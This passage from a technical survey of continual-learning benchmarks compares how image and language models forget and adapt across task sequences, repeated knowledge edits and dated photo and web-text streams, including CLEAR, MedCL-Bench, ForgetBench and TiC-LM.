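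| Test, without being told the task | Images stored | GDumb, final accuracy (%) | Best rival in the same comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 200 | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 |

On split MNIST, GDumb trained on less than 1% of the training images and beat every rival method. The rivals stored the same number of images and also saw the rest of the data, but this gave them no advantage over GDumb. In a comparison of training time, GDumb took 60 seconds, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method took 5,238 seconds on a faster graphics card.

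BiC clearly wins in the last row. CIFAR-100 is a harder problem, and 2,000 stored images leave only 20 per class. BiC could also make many passes over each task's full data. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the smallest tests, where a few dozen images per class are enough to learn the whole problem.

Dividing the same photographs differently reversed the ranking of GDumb and BiC. The network first learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 together, then one more class in each of 50 updates. Averaged over all stages, GDumb scored 58.4% and BiC 47.1%, whereas with 20 equal tasks BiC had led by 63.8% to 45.2%. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods like BiC get worse as the number of updates grows.

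*GDumb* casts doubt on the value of what competing methods remember. A later paper, *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), reports that random features computed from raw pixels consistently beat the features that deep networks learn in online continual learning, where training uses each example only once.

### Settings chosen with hindsight

A method's settings, such as its learning rate or the strength of its penalty, can matter more than the choice of method. Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh cite earlier work by Mirzadeh and others in which plain fine-tuning with well-chosen settings beat A-GEM and several other specialised methods.

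Researchers usually choose the settings by training on the whole sequence with many combinations, then report the best combination's result on that same sequence. A developer updating a real model cannot do this, because the later data do not exist yet. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) had already warned that results obtained this way may be too good to reproduce in practice.

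Cha and Cho (2024) ran about 8,000 experiments in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* to measure how much the practice matters. They tuned each method on one data set, trying 30 random combinations of settings with five class orders each. They then ran each method with its best combination on a second data set, divided into the same number of tasks. In one case, both data sets came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and each had 100 classes that the other lacked.

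On the data used for tuning, newer methods generally beat older ones, as their papers had reported. On the new data, the three newest methods, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, fell well below WA, BiC and PODNet, which date from 2019 and 2020. BEEF's training broke down completely for some random starting points. DER, from 2021, did well on both data sets, but its network grows with every task.

Methods that start from a pretrained image network showed a similar pattern. EASE, the newest of these methods, often did worse than the older RanPAC, which was unstable on some tasks. The reversal was not universal, since FOSTER beat DER in one test where the two data sets differed greatly. Still, a lead of a few points on a familiar sequence is weak evidence that a method will do better on a new sequence.

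Cha and Cho tested only image classification, but they note that studies of large language models commonly tune their settings the same way.

### Language tasks in a row

TRACE, a 2023 benchmark, applies the task-sequence design to large language models. According to Chen and colleagues, its eight tasks cover specialist subjects, several languages, programming and mathematical reasoning. The model mostly writes free answers instead of choosing from a list, and it is scored on average final performance and forgetting. Later benchmarks have used the same design for narrower purposes. MRCL tests reinforcement learning on five image-and-text tasks, and others focus on medicine or on editing single facts.

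The order of the tasks strongly affects scores on these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compare seven methods on T5-Large, an older Google language model, using a sequence of 15 text-classification tasks. Training one set of LoRA matrices on all the tasks in turn gave an average final score of 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in another. O-LoRA keeps the matrices for each new task at right angles to the earlier ones, and its score changed only from 65.3 to 67.0. But on a second benchmark with more varied instructions, O-LoRA scored between 26 and 33, and no method was best on both final performance and forgetting.

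Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of order more thoroughly in *MedCL-Bench*. They used ten public data sets of medical text, with tasks that include answering research questions, checking scientific claims, identifying how drugs interact and labelling articles about COVID-19 by topic. They trained T5-base, a 222-million-parameter model, on the data sets one after another in eight random orders, using eleven training strategies. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight orders.

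| Strategy | Final average over ten tasks (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.4 to 36.2 | −57.7 to −31.7 |
| O-LoRA | 35.1 to 47.6 | −43.9 to −29.3 |
| EWC | 41.3 to 56.2 | −33.8 to −17.1 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes (L2) | 51.9 to 69.9 | −24.1 to −5.2 |
| Replay | 58.1 to 63.6 | −16.4 to −5.3 |
| GEM (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | 66.8 to 73.7 | −6.9 to −1.3 |
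| Separate adapter module for each task | 72.0 to 73.3 | not reported |
| Joint training on all ten | 75.2 to 77.0 | does not apply |

With plain fine-tuning, the model forgot most of what it had learned, regardless of task order. Separate modules scored within a few points of joint training and gave the best retention for the computing time used.

In a test with only one task order, the ranking of some methods could have depended on which order was chosen. Replay scored higher than the L2 penalty in the first order, 58.1 to 53.3, but lower in the eighth, 60.9 to 69.9. Zeng and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two across all eight orders.

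O-LoRA's scores fell by 29 to 44 points on the medical tasks, which is also hard to reconcile with the result from Chen and colleagues. On their 15 classification tasks, it had the lowest forgetting of the seven methods, at 2 to 3 points. Both studies used T5 models, so the difference probably comes from the tasks, the training settings or each team's implementation, but neither study separates their effects.

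Forgetting also varies with the kind of task. The model forgot most on the COVID-19 articles, where one article can have several overlapping labels, and least on multiple-choice questions and on classifying relations between substances. A benchmark's average forgetting therefore depends on its mix of answer formats.

The methods ranked differently again when Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with two Qwen models, which have the more modern design of today's chat assistants. These runs used a single task order and half as many passes over the data.

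| Strategy | T5-base, final average (%) | Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters, final average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| EWC | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| GEM | 68.8 | 38.2 |
| Separate adapter module for each task | 68.4 | 59.7 |

GEM dropped from the best of these four to the worst, behind plain fine-tuning. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did better with many of the methods, especially the penalties and replay. Only one task order was tested, so some of these changes could be due to chance, although GEM's 30-point drop is larger than any effect of order it had shown on T5-base.

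Zeng and colleagues motivate the benchmark with changes in medical knowledge, such as revised treatment guidelines, but the benchmark does not include such changes. Its tasks arrive in random order, and no later data set corrects an earlier one.

### Five hundred edits in a row

Some medical knowledge changes one fact at a time, and developers can try to update a model the same way. Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's parameters, without ordinary retraining, so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such edits last when more edits follow.

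The experiments applied 500 edits in succession and, after every ten, tested the model on all the facts edited so far. They covered four editing methods (MEMIT, WISE, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit) and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The longest sequence is 500 edits because most combinations of method and model degraded badly beyond that point in preliminary runs.

One set of edits changes an isolated detail about an invented person, such as lowering their age from 79 to 22. Only AlphaEdit made such edits last, and its results varied widely across models.

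| Model edited with AlphaEdit | Newest edit recalled (%) | Earlier edits recalled (%) | Change in accuracy when the question is reworded (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 56 | 27.5 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98 | 73.3 | −16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 92 | 88.5 | −55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 100 | 97.9 | −93.0 |

AlphaEdit confines each edit to directions in the parameters that should leave protected knowledge unchanged. On DeepSeek-R1, 97.9% of earlier edits were still in place when tested with the original wording, but accuracy fell by 93 points when the researchers rephrased the questions. The model had mostly learned to answer the exact wording of each question. A benchmark that used only that wording would have rated this the best result in the study.

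The other three methods failed differently. WISE and UltraEdit recalled at most 12% of the newest edits and 7% of the earlier ones, so most of those facts never entered the model and there was little to forget. MEMIT damaged the Llama models so badly that only about 0.1% of the words they produced were valid. One ForgetBench score measures how often a correct answer is still correct ten edits later. On DeepSeek-R1, MEMIT scored slightly higher than AlphaEdit on this measure (0.988 to 0.962), but it had very few correct answers to lose.

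*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a simple way to separate forgetting from failure to learn. After a long series of edits to models that process images and text, it compares scores on the first quarter of the edits with scores on the last quarter. Methods that fine-tune the model's own parameters scored much higher on the recent edits, which indicates forgetting. WISE scored about equally badly on both. With 250 edits, the scores of two of the fine-tuning methods fell to almost zero.

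Gu and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network, such as which user followed one person and shared a post about space. UltraEdit recalled 51% to 76% of earlier edits on these questions, compared with 2% to 7% on isolated facts. Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the connections between the facts, which give the model more than one way to reach an answer. But part of the improvement must come from the multiple-choice format. Their example question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and WISE scored 26% and 28% on the two Llama models.

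ForgetBench applies 500 updates in sequence, compared with eight in TRACE and ten in MedCL-Bench. But each update changes only one randomly invented fact, so all 500 together contain much less new material than a month of news. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not capture how real knowledge changes, and that their results cover editing, not continued pretraining.

### What the language benchmarks leave out

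Chen and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2026 and listed gaps in its benchmarks. The largest is alignment, the training that makes a model follow human preferences and safety rules. They found only one benchmark dedicated to repeated alignment updates. It is small, with six tasks, and few researchers use it.

They distinguish two problems that such a benchmark would have to cover. In alignment forgetting, a model stops following a rule it used to follow. In alignment conflict, two current rules contradict each other, for example when a newly preferred kind of answer breaks an older safety rule. Most current methods address only the first problem, and no benchmark tests the second. Developers also change some rules on purpose, so a benchmark would need to specify which old behaviour should remain after each update.

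The gap matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as Cao and colleagues found. Tests like these would not detect this unless they also included harmful requests.

Most benchmarks are also short, with between 5 and 15 tasks. Chen and colleagues consider this too few to show long-term behaviour and call for sequences of 50 or more, though their own comparison has at most 15. A sequence of eight tasks may be too short to reveal small losses that build up, or storage and computing needs that grow with each task.

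They also object that researchers test each stage of training separately. Developers pretrain a model further, then fine-tune it, then align it, and an error in one stage can carry over into the next or undo its gains. Chen and colleagues know of no systematic method for diagnosing such effects. Few studies report forward transfer, although a pretrained language model should have plenty of it. No common benchmark covers replay, penalties and separate modules under the same fine-tuning rules, so results from different papers are hard to compare. MedCL-Bench is such a benchmark for medical text only, and its rankings changed with the task order and the model.

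## Dated image streams and the CLEAR benchmark

Researchers chose the order of the tasks in CL-Gym, TRACE and MedCL-Bench, and one task often has little to do with the next. With data that change over time, by contrast, most of what a model learned from last year's data still applies this year. Photographs are convenient for studying such change because photo-sharing sites record the date of every upload.

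Lin and colleagues built CLEAR, which they describe as the first continual image-recognition benchmark based on natural change over time. It tests image classifiers, not language models. It is unrelated to the replay method for reinforcement learning also called CLEAR.

### Ten changing concepts in eleven buckets

The images come from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million photographs and videos uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Lin and colleagues downloaded a random 7.8 million images, sorted them by upload date and divided them into 11 equal buckets of about 700,000. People uploaded fewer photographs in the early years, so the first bucket runs from January 2004 to April 2007. The other ten cover seven to twelve months each, and the last ends in April 2014. Only those ten have labels, so the labelled part of CLEAR spans seven years, although the images cover a decade.

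CLEAR uses ten concepts whose appearance changes: computer, camera, bus, sweater, dress, racing, hockey, cosplay, baseball and soccer. Over the decade, for instance, smartphones began to count as cameras, and cosplayers dressed as new characters. An eleventh class, called background, contains images that match none of the ten.

Labelling 700,000 images per bucket by hand would have cost too much, so the team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. They ranked each bucket's images against short queries such as "laptop" and kept the top 0.1% for each query. About 20% of these choices were wrong, so at least three paid workers checked every image. This left 300 images per class, or 3,300 labelled images, in each bucket.

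Picking concepts that change quickly makes the drift in CLEAR larger than in an average set of classes, but ranking photographs by CLIP may make it smaller, because it keeps those that best fit a standard description. In *TiC-CLIP*, a later and much larger benchmark, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) found preliminary evidence that filtering web images with CLIP favours older ones.

### Testing on the next period

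Researchers usually divide each bucket at random, train on 70% of its labelled images (70% is 2,310 images in CLEAR) and test on the other 30%. The test photographs come from the same months as the training photographs, and are likely to show the same phone models, sports events and costumes. A model in use only receives photographs taken after its training ends, so its accuracy will probably be lower than it was on the test.

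Lin and colleagues propose testing on the next period instead. The model trains on all 3,300 labelled images in the first labelled bucket and is tested on all 3,300 in the second. Those test images then become its next training set, the third bucket becomes the next test, and so on. Methods that use replay can store up to one bucket's worth of images in addition to the current bucket.

This protocol provides 43% more training images per bucket and more than three times as many test images. However, it uses every past image for training, which leaves none for measuring forgetting, so the team ran both protocols.

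In the table, the ResNet18 rows are for a standard 18-layer image network trained from scratch on the labelled images. For the linear rows, the team pretrained a larger network on the unlabelled photographs in the earliest bucket, froze it, and trained only a final layer on the labelled images. All figures are average accuracies in percent. The first three columns come from the 70/30 split and the last from the next-period protocol.

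| Method | Same period | Next period | All past periods | Next period, training on full buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet18, LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| ResNet18, replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| ResNet18, GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Linear, EWC | 91.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Linear, replay | 91.7 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 91.4 |
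| Linear, GDumb | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Linear, newest bucket only, no protection | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 91.1 |

For EWC with a ResNet18, testing on the same period overstated accuracy on the next period by 2.3 points. Training on the full bucket instead of 70% of it raised next-period accuracy by 2.8 points, so holding back 30% of such a small data set lowered accuracy slightly more than several months of drift did.

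Pretraining raised accuracy by about 14 points, while EWC, LwF and replay differed from one another by little more than a point on the same period. The pretraining images all predate the labelled ones, so the frozen network could not have learned anything about later years.

GDumb, which retrains from scratch on a small store of images, trails the other methods by a wide margin, although it had beaten its rivals on small artificial tests. Lin and colleagues think this is because it discards what earlier models learned, which is useful when change is gradual. Their other results suggest this is only part of the reason. With one bucket of stored images sampled evenly from the past, a linear layer retrained from scratch reached 88.4% on the same period, and one that continued from its previous weights reached 89.5%. Retraining from scratch therefore lowered accuracy by only about one point.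 GDumb reached 85.5%, and the remaining gap of about three points must come from other differences in how it stores images or trains.

### Where the losses fell

EWC averaged 76.5% accuracy on past periods and 76.6% on the current one. LwF and replay did better on past photographs than on current ones. On these figures, seven years of drift caused almost no forgetting, and accuracy fell only on photographs from future periods. EWC contributed little to this result, since a linear layer trained only on the newest bucket, without any protection against forgetting, did just as well as EWC on past periods.

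But the averages make forgetting look smaller than it is. The final model contributes nine of the 45 scores on past periods and the second model only one, so the average mostly reflects late models, which have had the most training. The average over all future periods mostly reflects the less-trained early models. Garg and colleagues also warn that such averages can be biased, and they report a revised version.

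A retrained reference model gives a fairer comparison, because the same weighting applies to both models. Lin and colleagues included one, a linear layer trained from scratch at every stage on all the images so far.

| Average accuracy (%) on | Newest bucket only | Retrained on all images so far | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period | 91.6 | 91.7 | 0.1 |
| Next period | 90.5 | 91.2 | 0.7 |
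| All past periods | 91.7 | 92.6 | 0.9 |
| All future periods | 88.5 | 88.8 | 0.3 |

Some forgetting occurred, but it lowered accuracy by less than a point. A stronger reference, which kept all the images and continued from its previous weights, reached 93.3% on past periods, 1.6 points more than training on the newest bucket alone.

Old images did little to improve accuracy on future images, where the retrained model reached only 88.8%. The effect of time is clearest in the linear layer trained on the first labelled bucket, which scored 90% on photographs from that period and 82% on those from the last bucket, about six years later. A linear layer trained only on the first bucket averaged 86.7% across all ten buckets, about five points less than one that kept training on new buckets.

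Forgetting is probably low because every bucket contains the same 11 classes. Training on photographs of laptops from 2012 also helps the model recognise laptops from 2008, so the gradients for new and old photographs should mostly point in similar directions. In Split CIFAR-100, classes from earlier tasks do not appear in later ones.

Researchers still use CLEAR as an example of realistic change. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) includes the 100-class version, which Lin and colleagues released in July 2022, among its real-world benchmarks. In the 11-class version with pretrained features, eliminating forgetting could improve accuracy by only a point or two, so that setup is a weak test of how well a method protects old knowledge.

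### How far accuracy falls with time

Other dated collections better show how much accuracy depends on the task. Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021), in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts*, built CLOC from 39 million photographs in the same Flickr collection. The model must identify which of 712 regions of the world a photograph comes from. It is tested on each new batch of photographs before training on it, as in CLEAR's next-period protocol. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) cites a range of their experiments as evidence that the photographs change gradually. Storing more old images for replay did not always help.

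Locating photographs is hard even without drift. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), ordinary training on CLOC gives between 10% and 20% accuracy on held-out images. The paper also notes that scores from different studies may not be comparable, because Cai, Sener and Koltun removed some of the short-term correlations between neighbouring photographs and several later studies did not. Leaving them in probably makes the test easier, since people often upload several photographs from one place.

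Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, measured how far accuracy falls over a longer span. They collected 951,176 Flickr images of 107 classes from five two-year periods between 2007–2008 and 2019–2020. For each period, they trained a linear layer on features from a frozen pretrained network, using 200 images per class, and tested it on all five periods. The largest loss in accuracy between any two periods was 5.5% with features from CLIP, 7.2% with DinoV2 (pretrained without labels) and 9.0% with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

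Accuracy generally fell as the gap between training and test periods grew, whether the test photographs were older or newer. Man-made objects such as clothing and household goods changed most, while animals and plants changed least. With 20 training images per class, the average loss between periods was 2.0% instead of 3.8%, so a test with few training images can make drift look smaller. Continual learning methods reduced the losses on past periods but not on future ones.

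Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, compared drift across five data sets, only two of which contain images. They trained models on the earlier years and compared accuracy on held-out data from those years with accuracy on data from later years. The table shows the results of ordinary training on all the earlier years together. The figures for predicting deaths in hospital are AUC scores, on which random guessing gets 50.

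| Task | Score on the training years | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The abstract of *Wild-Time* reports an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. The time spans also differ widely. The yearbook portraits run from 1930 to 2013, split at 1970, while the satellite test covers only the two years after training. The drop doesn't always grow with time, as models did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

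These drops are probably larger than usual, because Yao and colleagues accepted only data sets in which performance fell substantially. In their tests, training on the years in order, instead of all together, raised accuracy on later research titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. Adding EWC to the year-by-year training changed each figure by at most 0.3 points.

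### Replay with billions of images

CLEAR's fixed list of 11 classes keeps forgetting low, but a model that must match images with any kind of caption can forget much more. Garg and colleagues tested CLIP models, which do this, on 12.7 billion image–caption pairs from web pages, dated from 2014 to 2022. They trained the models from scratch and updated them once a year from 2016 to 2022, combining the earliest data into the first step. They measured how often a model ranked the correct caption first for an image, or the correct image first for a caption.

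Every method had the same computing budget for each yearly update, except a reference model that was retrained from scratch on all data each year, with a budget that grew in proportion to the number of years. Over seven updates, the reference model used 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 yearly budgets, four times as many as the other methods. The table shows the results of the second-largest set of runs.

| Training at each update | Past years (%) | Same year (%) | Future years (%) | Relative computation |
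|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 1 |
| New data and an equal sample of each past year | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 | 1 |
| New data and all old data | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 | 1 |
| Retraining from scratch on everything | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 4 |

Without replay, the model fell 11.7 points short of the reference on past years but only 0.2 points short on the current year. This is much more forgetting than in CLEAR, where training on the newest bucket alone lowered the score by less than a point.

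Garg and colleagues ran the same comparison on 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC100M, the collection behind CLEAR. Their model scored 42.2% on past years without replay and 66.4% when it replayed all the old data. The photographs are therefore unlikely to explain the low forgetting in CLEAR. The more likely reason is that CLEAR's classifier learns only 11 classes, which recur in every bucket. But without replay, their model was also 12 points worse on the current year, so part of its deficit came from seeing less data rather than from forgetting.

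Garg and colleagues advise continuing from the last model and replaying all old data where storage and data-retention rules allow. On standard image tests, this approach scored lower than full retraining, by 4.7 points on ImageNet in the runs above. Adding about 50% more computation closed most of that gap and still used 2.7 times less computation than retraining.

A developer who cannot keep all the old data can store about one update's worth, divided equally among past years. By the last update, this store was 3.5 times smaller than the full archive, and scores stayed within about 2 points of those from replaying everything. Dividing the store equally worked slightly better than giving each year half the share of the year after it.

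LwF was less useful. Garg and colleagues write that it improved scores on past years by 7% in the medium-sized runs, but their results table shows 25.6% with LwF and 25.7% without it. Full replay reached 33.8% in the same runs with about a fifth less computation than LwF.

Replay made almost no difference on future years. All four methods in the table scored between 41.1% and 41.8%, even full retraining, which used four times the computation. Only newer data could improve those scores, and how much it helps depends on the subject. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, did about 8% worse at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022 than newer models trained on data up to 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19 and absent for photographs from Flickr. On a classification test with dated images, the gap averaged only about 1%, but was about 4% for motor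 vehicles.

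## Dated text streams and the TiC-LM benchmark

Text is as easy to date as photographs. News sites date their articles, Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages, and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, has released large samples of it for more than a decade. Researchers have used all three to test how language models handle change over time.

The first of these benchmarks, TemporalWiki (Jang et al., 2022), StreamingQA (Liška et al., 2022) and EvolvingQA (Kim et al., 2024), were small.

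| Benchmark | Text | Period | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TemporalWiki | Wikipedia | Second half of 2021 | Facts that changed between monthly snapshots, and facts that did not |
| StreamingQA | English news | 2007 to 2020 | Dated questions, as the model reads new articles quarter by quarter |
| EvolvingQA | Wikipedia | Six months of 2023 | Questions about new, changed and unchanged facts |

Jang and colleagues found that training only on the differences between snapshots gave similar or better perplexity than training on each whole snapshot, with about a twelfth of the computation. Liška and colleagues updated their models without full retraining or catastrophic forgetting. Kim and colleagues found that continual learning methods struggled to replace outdated facts. Each benchmark covers one kind of text, and two of them cover less than a year.

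### Eleven years of web text

TiC-LM, which Li and colleagues at Apple and the University of Washington published in 2025, is orders of magnitude larger. It uses 114 roughly monthly dumps of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024, though some calendar months have none. A model with 1 or 3 billion parameters trains on one dump at a time, in chronological order. Li and colleagues test it on web text kept out of training and on dated material from Wikipedia, the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and the documentation of programming libraries.

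Li and colleagues had reason to expect language models to become outdated quickly. In the 2024 workshop version of the study, they tested published models trained on data from before 2023. The models' perplexity on the nouns in Wikipedia articles was up to 45% higher for articles from 2024 than for those from before 2023.

The first month gets 110 billion tokens because a new model has to learn the language before it can learn what changed. The longest runs use 440 billion tokens, which leaves 330 billion for the other 113 months, or about 2.9 billion each. In the 220-billion-token runs, each later month gets slightly less than 1 billion.

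Replayed text from earlier months uses part of this small budget, and Li and colleagues tried two ways of dividing it. Under the 1/t rule, new text makes up 1/t of the update in month t, and the earlier months split the rest equally. In month 100, the new text and each of the 99 earlier months therefore get 1% of the update, or about 29 million tokens each. Under the one-half rule, the new text always gets half the update, and the earlier months split the other half equally. In month 100, that is about 1.5 billion tokens of new text and about 15 million from each earlier month.

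The two rules lead to very different totals, because the model replays an early month's text in many later updates and a late month's text in few. The next table shows how much training each month's text would supply in total over a run of 440 billion tokens.

| Position in the sequence | No replay (billion tokens) | One-half rule | 1/t rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Month 50 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
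| Month 100 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Month 114 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Under the 1/t rule, about 13 billion of the 330 billion tokens used across all updates would come from the month that was newest at the time. The rule gives every month so far equal weight at each update, so over the whole run it strongly favours old text.

### How far replay closes the gap

In the 440-billion-token run without replay, the 3-billion-parameter model had a regret of 0.082 on past months, where regret is the gap to a model retrained on all months. Li and colleagues then used old text for half of each update and lowered the peak learning rate with each successive update. Regret on past months fell to −0.002, so the model's perplexity was very slightly better than the retrained model's.

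That result is close to what Li and colleagues got by retraining a model from scratch every two years, which took 2.6 times as much computation. It does not show that updating a model works as well as retraining it on the same number of tokens, because the reference model had only half as much training. The result is still useful to a developer choosing between updating and retraining, because updating takes much less computation and the old text already exists.

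Replay can make a model worse on current text, as the 1/t rule shows. In a run of 220 billion tokens, regret with 1/t replay was 0.023 on past months, 0.074 on the current month and 0.178 on future months. With the same budget and no replay, regret on the current month was 0.027. Perplexity on current text was therefore about 8% worse than the reference model's with 1/t replay and about 3% worse without replay. The model trained with replay kept its old knowledge but had hardly any new text to learn from.

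Garg and colleagues advised replaying all the old data, but their stream had only seven yearly updates. New data therefore never became as small a share of the total as it does in month 100 of a monthly stream.

EWC and LwF performed worse than replay. In the workshop version, replay cut regret on past months by 60% compared with methods that changed the training algorithm or the loss. LwF may have done worse partly because it preserves the model's predictions only on the new text, and a model can keep those nearly the same while getting worse at the layouts and topics of web pages from 2014.

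### Subjects that need old text and subjects that don't

Average regret over web text hides large differences between subjects. Replay improved results on NumPy's documentation and on questions about mathematics, but worsened them on PyTorch's documentation and on Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange site for programmers.

These results fit the speed at which each subject changes. A proof posted in 2014 is still correct, while an answer about a software library may describe functions that no longer exist. Li and colleagues conclude that some subjects evolve faster than others and need different mixtures of old and new data. A developer who uses one replay share for the whole web will therefore lose performance on some subjects.

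Scores on Wikipedia facts can peak years after the matching dump. People keep writing about an election or a film long after the vote or release, so later dumps may teach the model more about it. The model has also had more training by then. Scoring each fact only once, right after the matching update, would miss this improvement. Measuring forgetting from that first score could show a gain even when the score had already fallen from its peak.

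Continual training did not fully match retraining on general ability either. Li and colleagues measured this with CORE, a set of 22 language tasks scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. A continually trained model scored 49.3 and the retrained one 50.6. The gap is small, but a developer would notice it, and it shows that a model can match the reference model on old web text and still do worse on other tasks.

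Li and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed share of replayed data suits every subject, and they call for replay that adapts to what the model needs. TiC-LM tests models only up to 3 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger ones. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) add in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that earlier work on updating models over time, including TiC-LM, mostly compared update methods on a fixed model. It left open how forgetting differs between model families and how later fine-tuning affects an update.

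*When to Review* (2026) proposes an adaptive replay scheduler that, like flashcard software, gives every old training example its own review date. When an example comes due, the scheduler converts the model's perplexity on it into a recall score. Examples that the model predicts badly return sooner than those it predicts well. The model has not forgotten much of the text that uniform replay repeats, so this method could protect the same knowledge with fewer old tokens. However, it could also keep replaying outdated text. A page about a discontinued software release, for example, may have high perplexity because the model has correctly adapted to newer text.

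### What changes in a web archive

A dated stream tests adaptation to a changing world only if the changes in the text come from the world. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured drift in three large training collections built from Common Crawl, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress. The mixes of topics and word types moved steadily away from those of 2013. The average embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, also moved away, and the drift within one collection could be as large as the difference between two collections.

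The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl had widened its coverage that year, adding pages within two links of a million popular sites, so part of the drift comes from a change in what the archive collects. TiC-LM uses the same archive, so its 2017 data is a broader sample of the web as well as a later one, and the added breadth may cause some of the forgetting measured in models trained through that year.

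A second change followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the two collections that extend past that date, estimates from a detector of machine-written text were flat before the release and rose sharply afterwards. Phrases typical of chat assistants also became more common. The other trends started years earlier, so machine-written text cannot explain them, though it may have sped them up.

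Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text and tested every model on every year. They subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year from each result, which, like regret, corrects for some years being harder to predict. The extra loss that remained grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the training year came first. For example, the 2015 model's extra loss on 2020 text was larger than the 2020 model's extra loss on 2015 text.

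In TiC-LM's run without replay, regret is likewise higher on future months than on past months. Thomas and colleagues trained each model on only one year of text, so forgetting cannot explain the models' losses on past text. This suggests that a continually trained model would do somewhat worse on old pages than on new ones even if it forgot nothing specific, because its most recent training was on a different kind of text.

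Drift also affects how informative a test score is. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 dated data sets, including StreamingQA, for which they list 16,307 questions. The previous year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average over all earlier years did. The direction of change depended on the task. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on StreamingQA questions from later years but worse at predicting the citations of later scientific papers, and a single score for all years would have hidden both trends.

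### Training in date order from the start

Developers normally shuffle text from all years together before pretraining. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl text in date order from 2018 to 2025. They used about 315 billion tokens per year, or 2.5 trillion in all. A TiC-LM run of 440 billion tokens uses roughly a tenth as much text per year after its first month. They saved a finished version of the model after each year of text and compared these versions with a model of the same design, given the same amount of training on shuffled text from 2020 to 2024.

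KairosQA is a new test with 7,167 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question is about a fact that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team. The right answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. The wrong options come mostly from neighbouring years, so a model has to know when each answer was correct. For 2024, the most recent model chose correctly about 58% of the time between two options and about 22% of the time among twelve, where guessing gives about 8%.

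Each yearly version did best on the year just before the end of its training data. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 but did little better than guessing on 2024, although its training data included text from that year. Published models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 also got worse as the questions became more recent. Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favours older facts because web archives repeat them so often.

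In exchange, the model trained in date order forgot some older facts relative to newer ones. It forgot less when it had to write the answer itself instead of ranking options. Later versions had trained on far more text, which partly made up for the forgetting. This also helps reconcile the result with the late peaks in TiC-LM's Wikipedia scores. Fabre and colleagues compare facts from different years within one model, which does best on the newest years. The late peaks come from testing successive models on the same month's facts. A later model can know those facts better than an earlier one did and still know the newest facts best.

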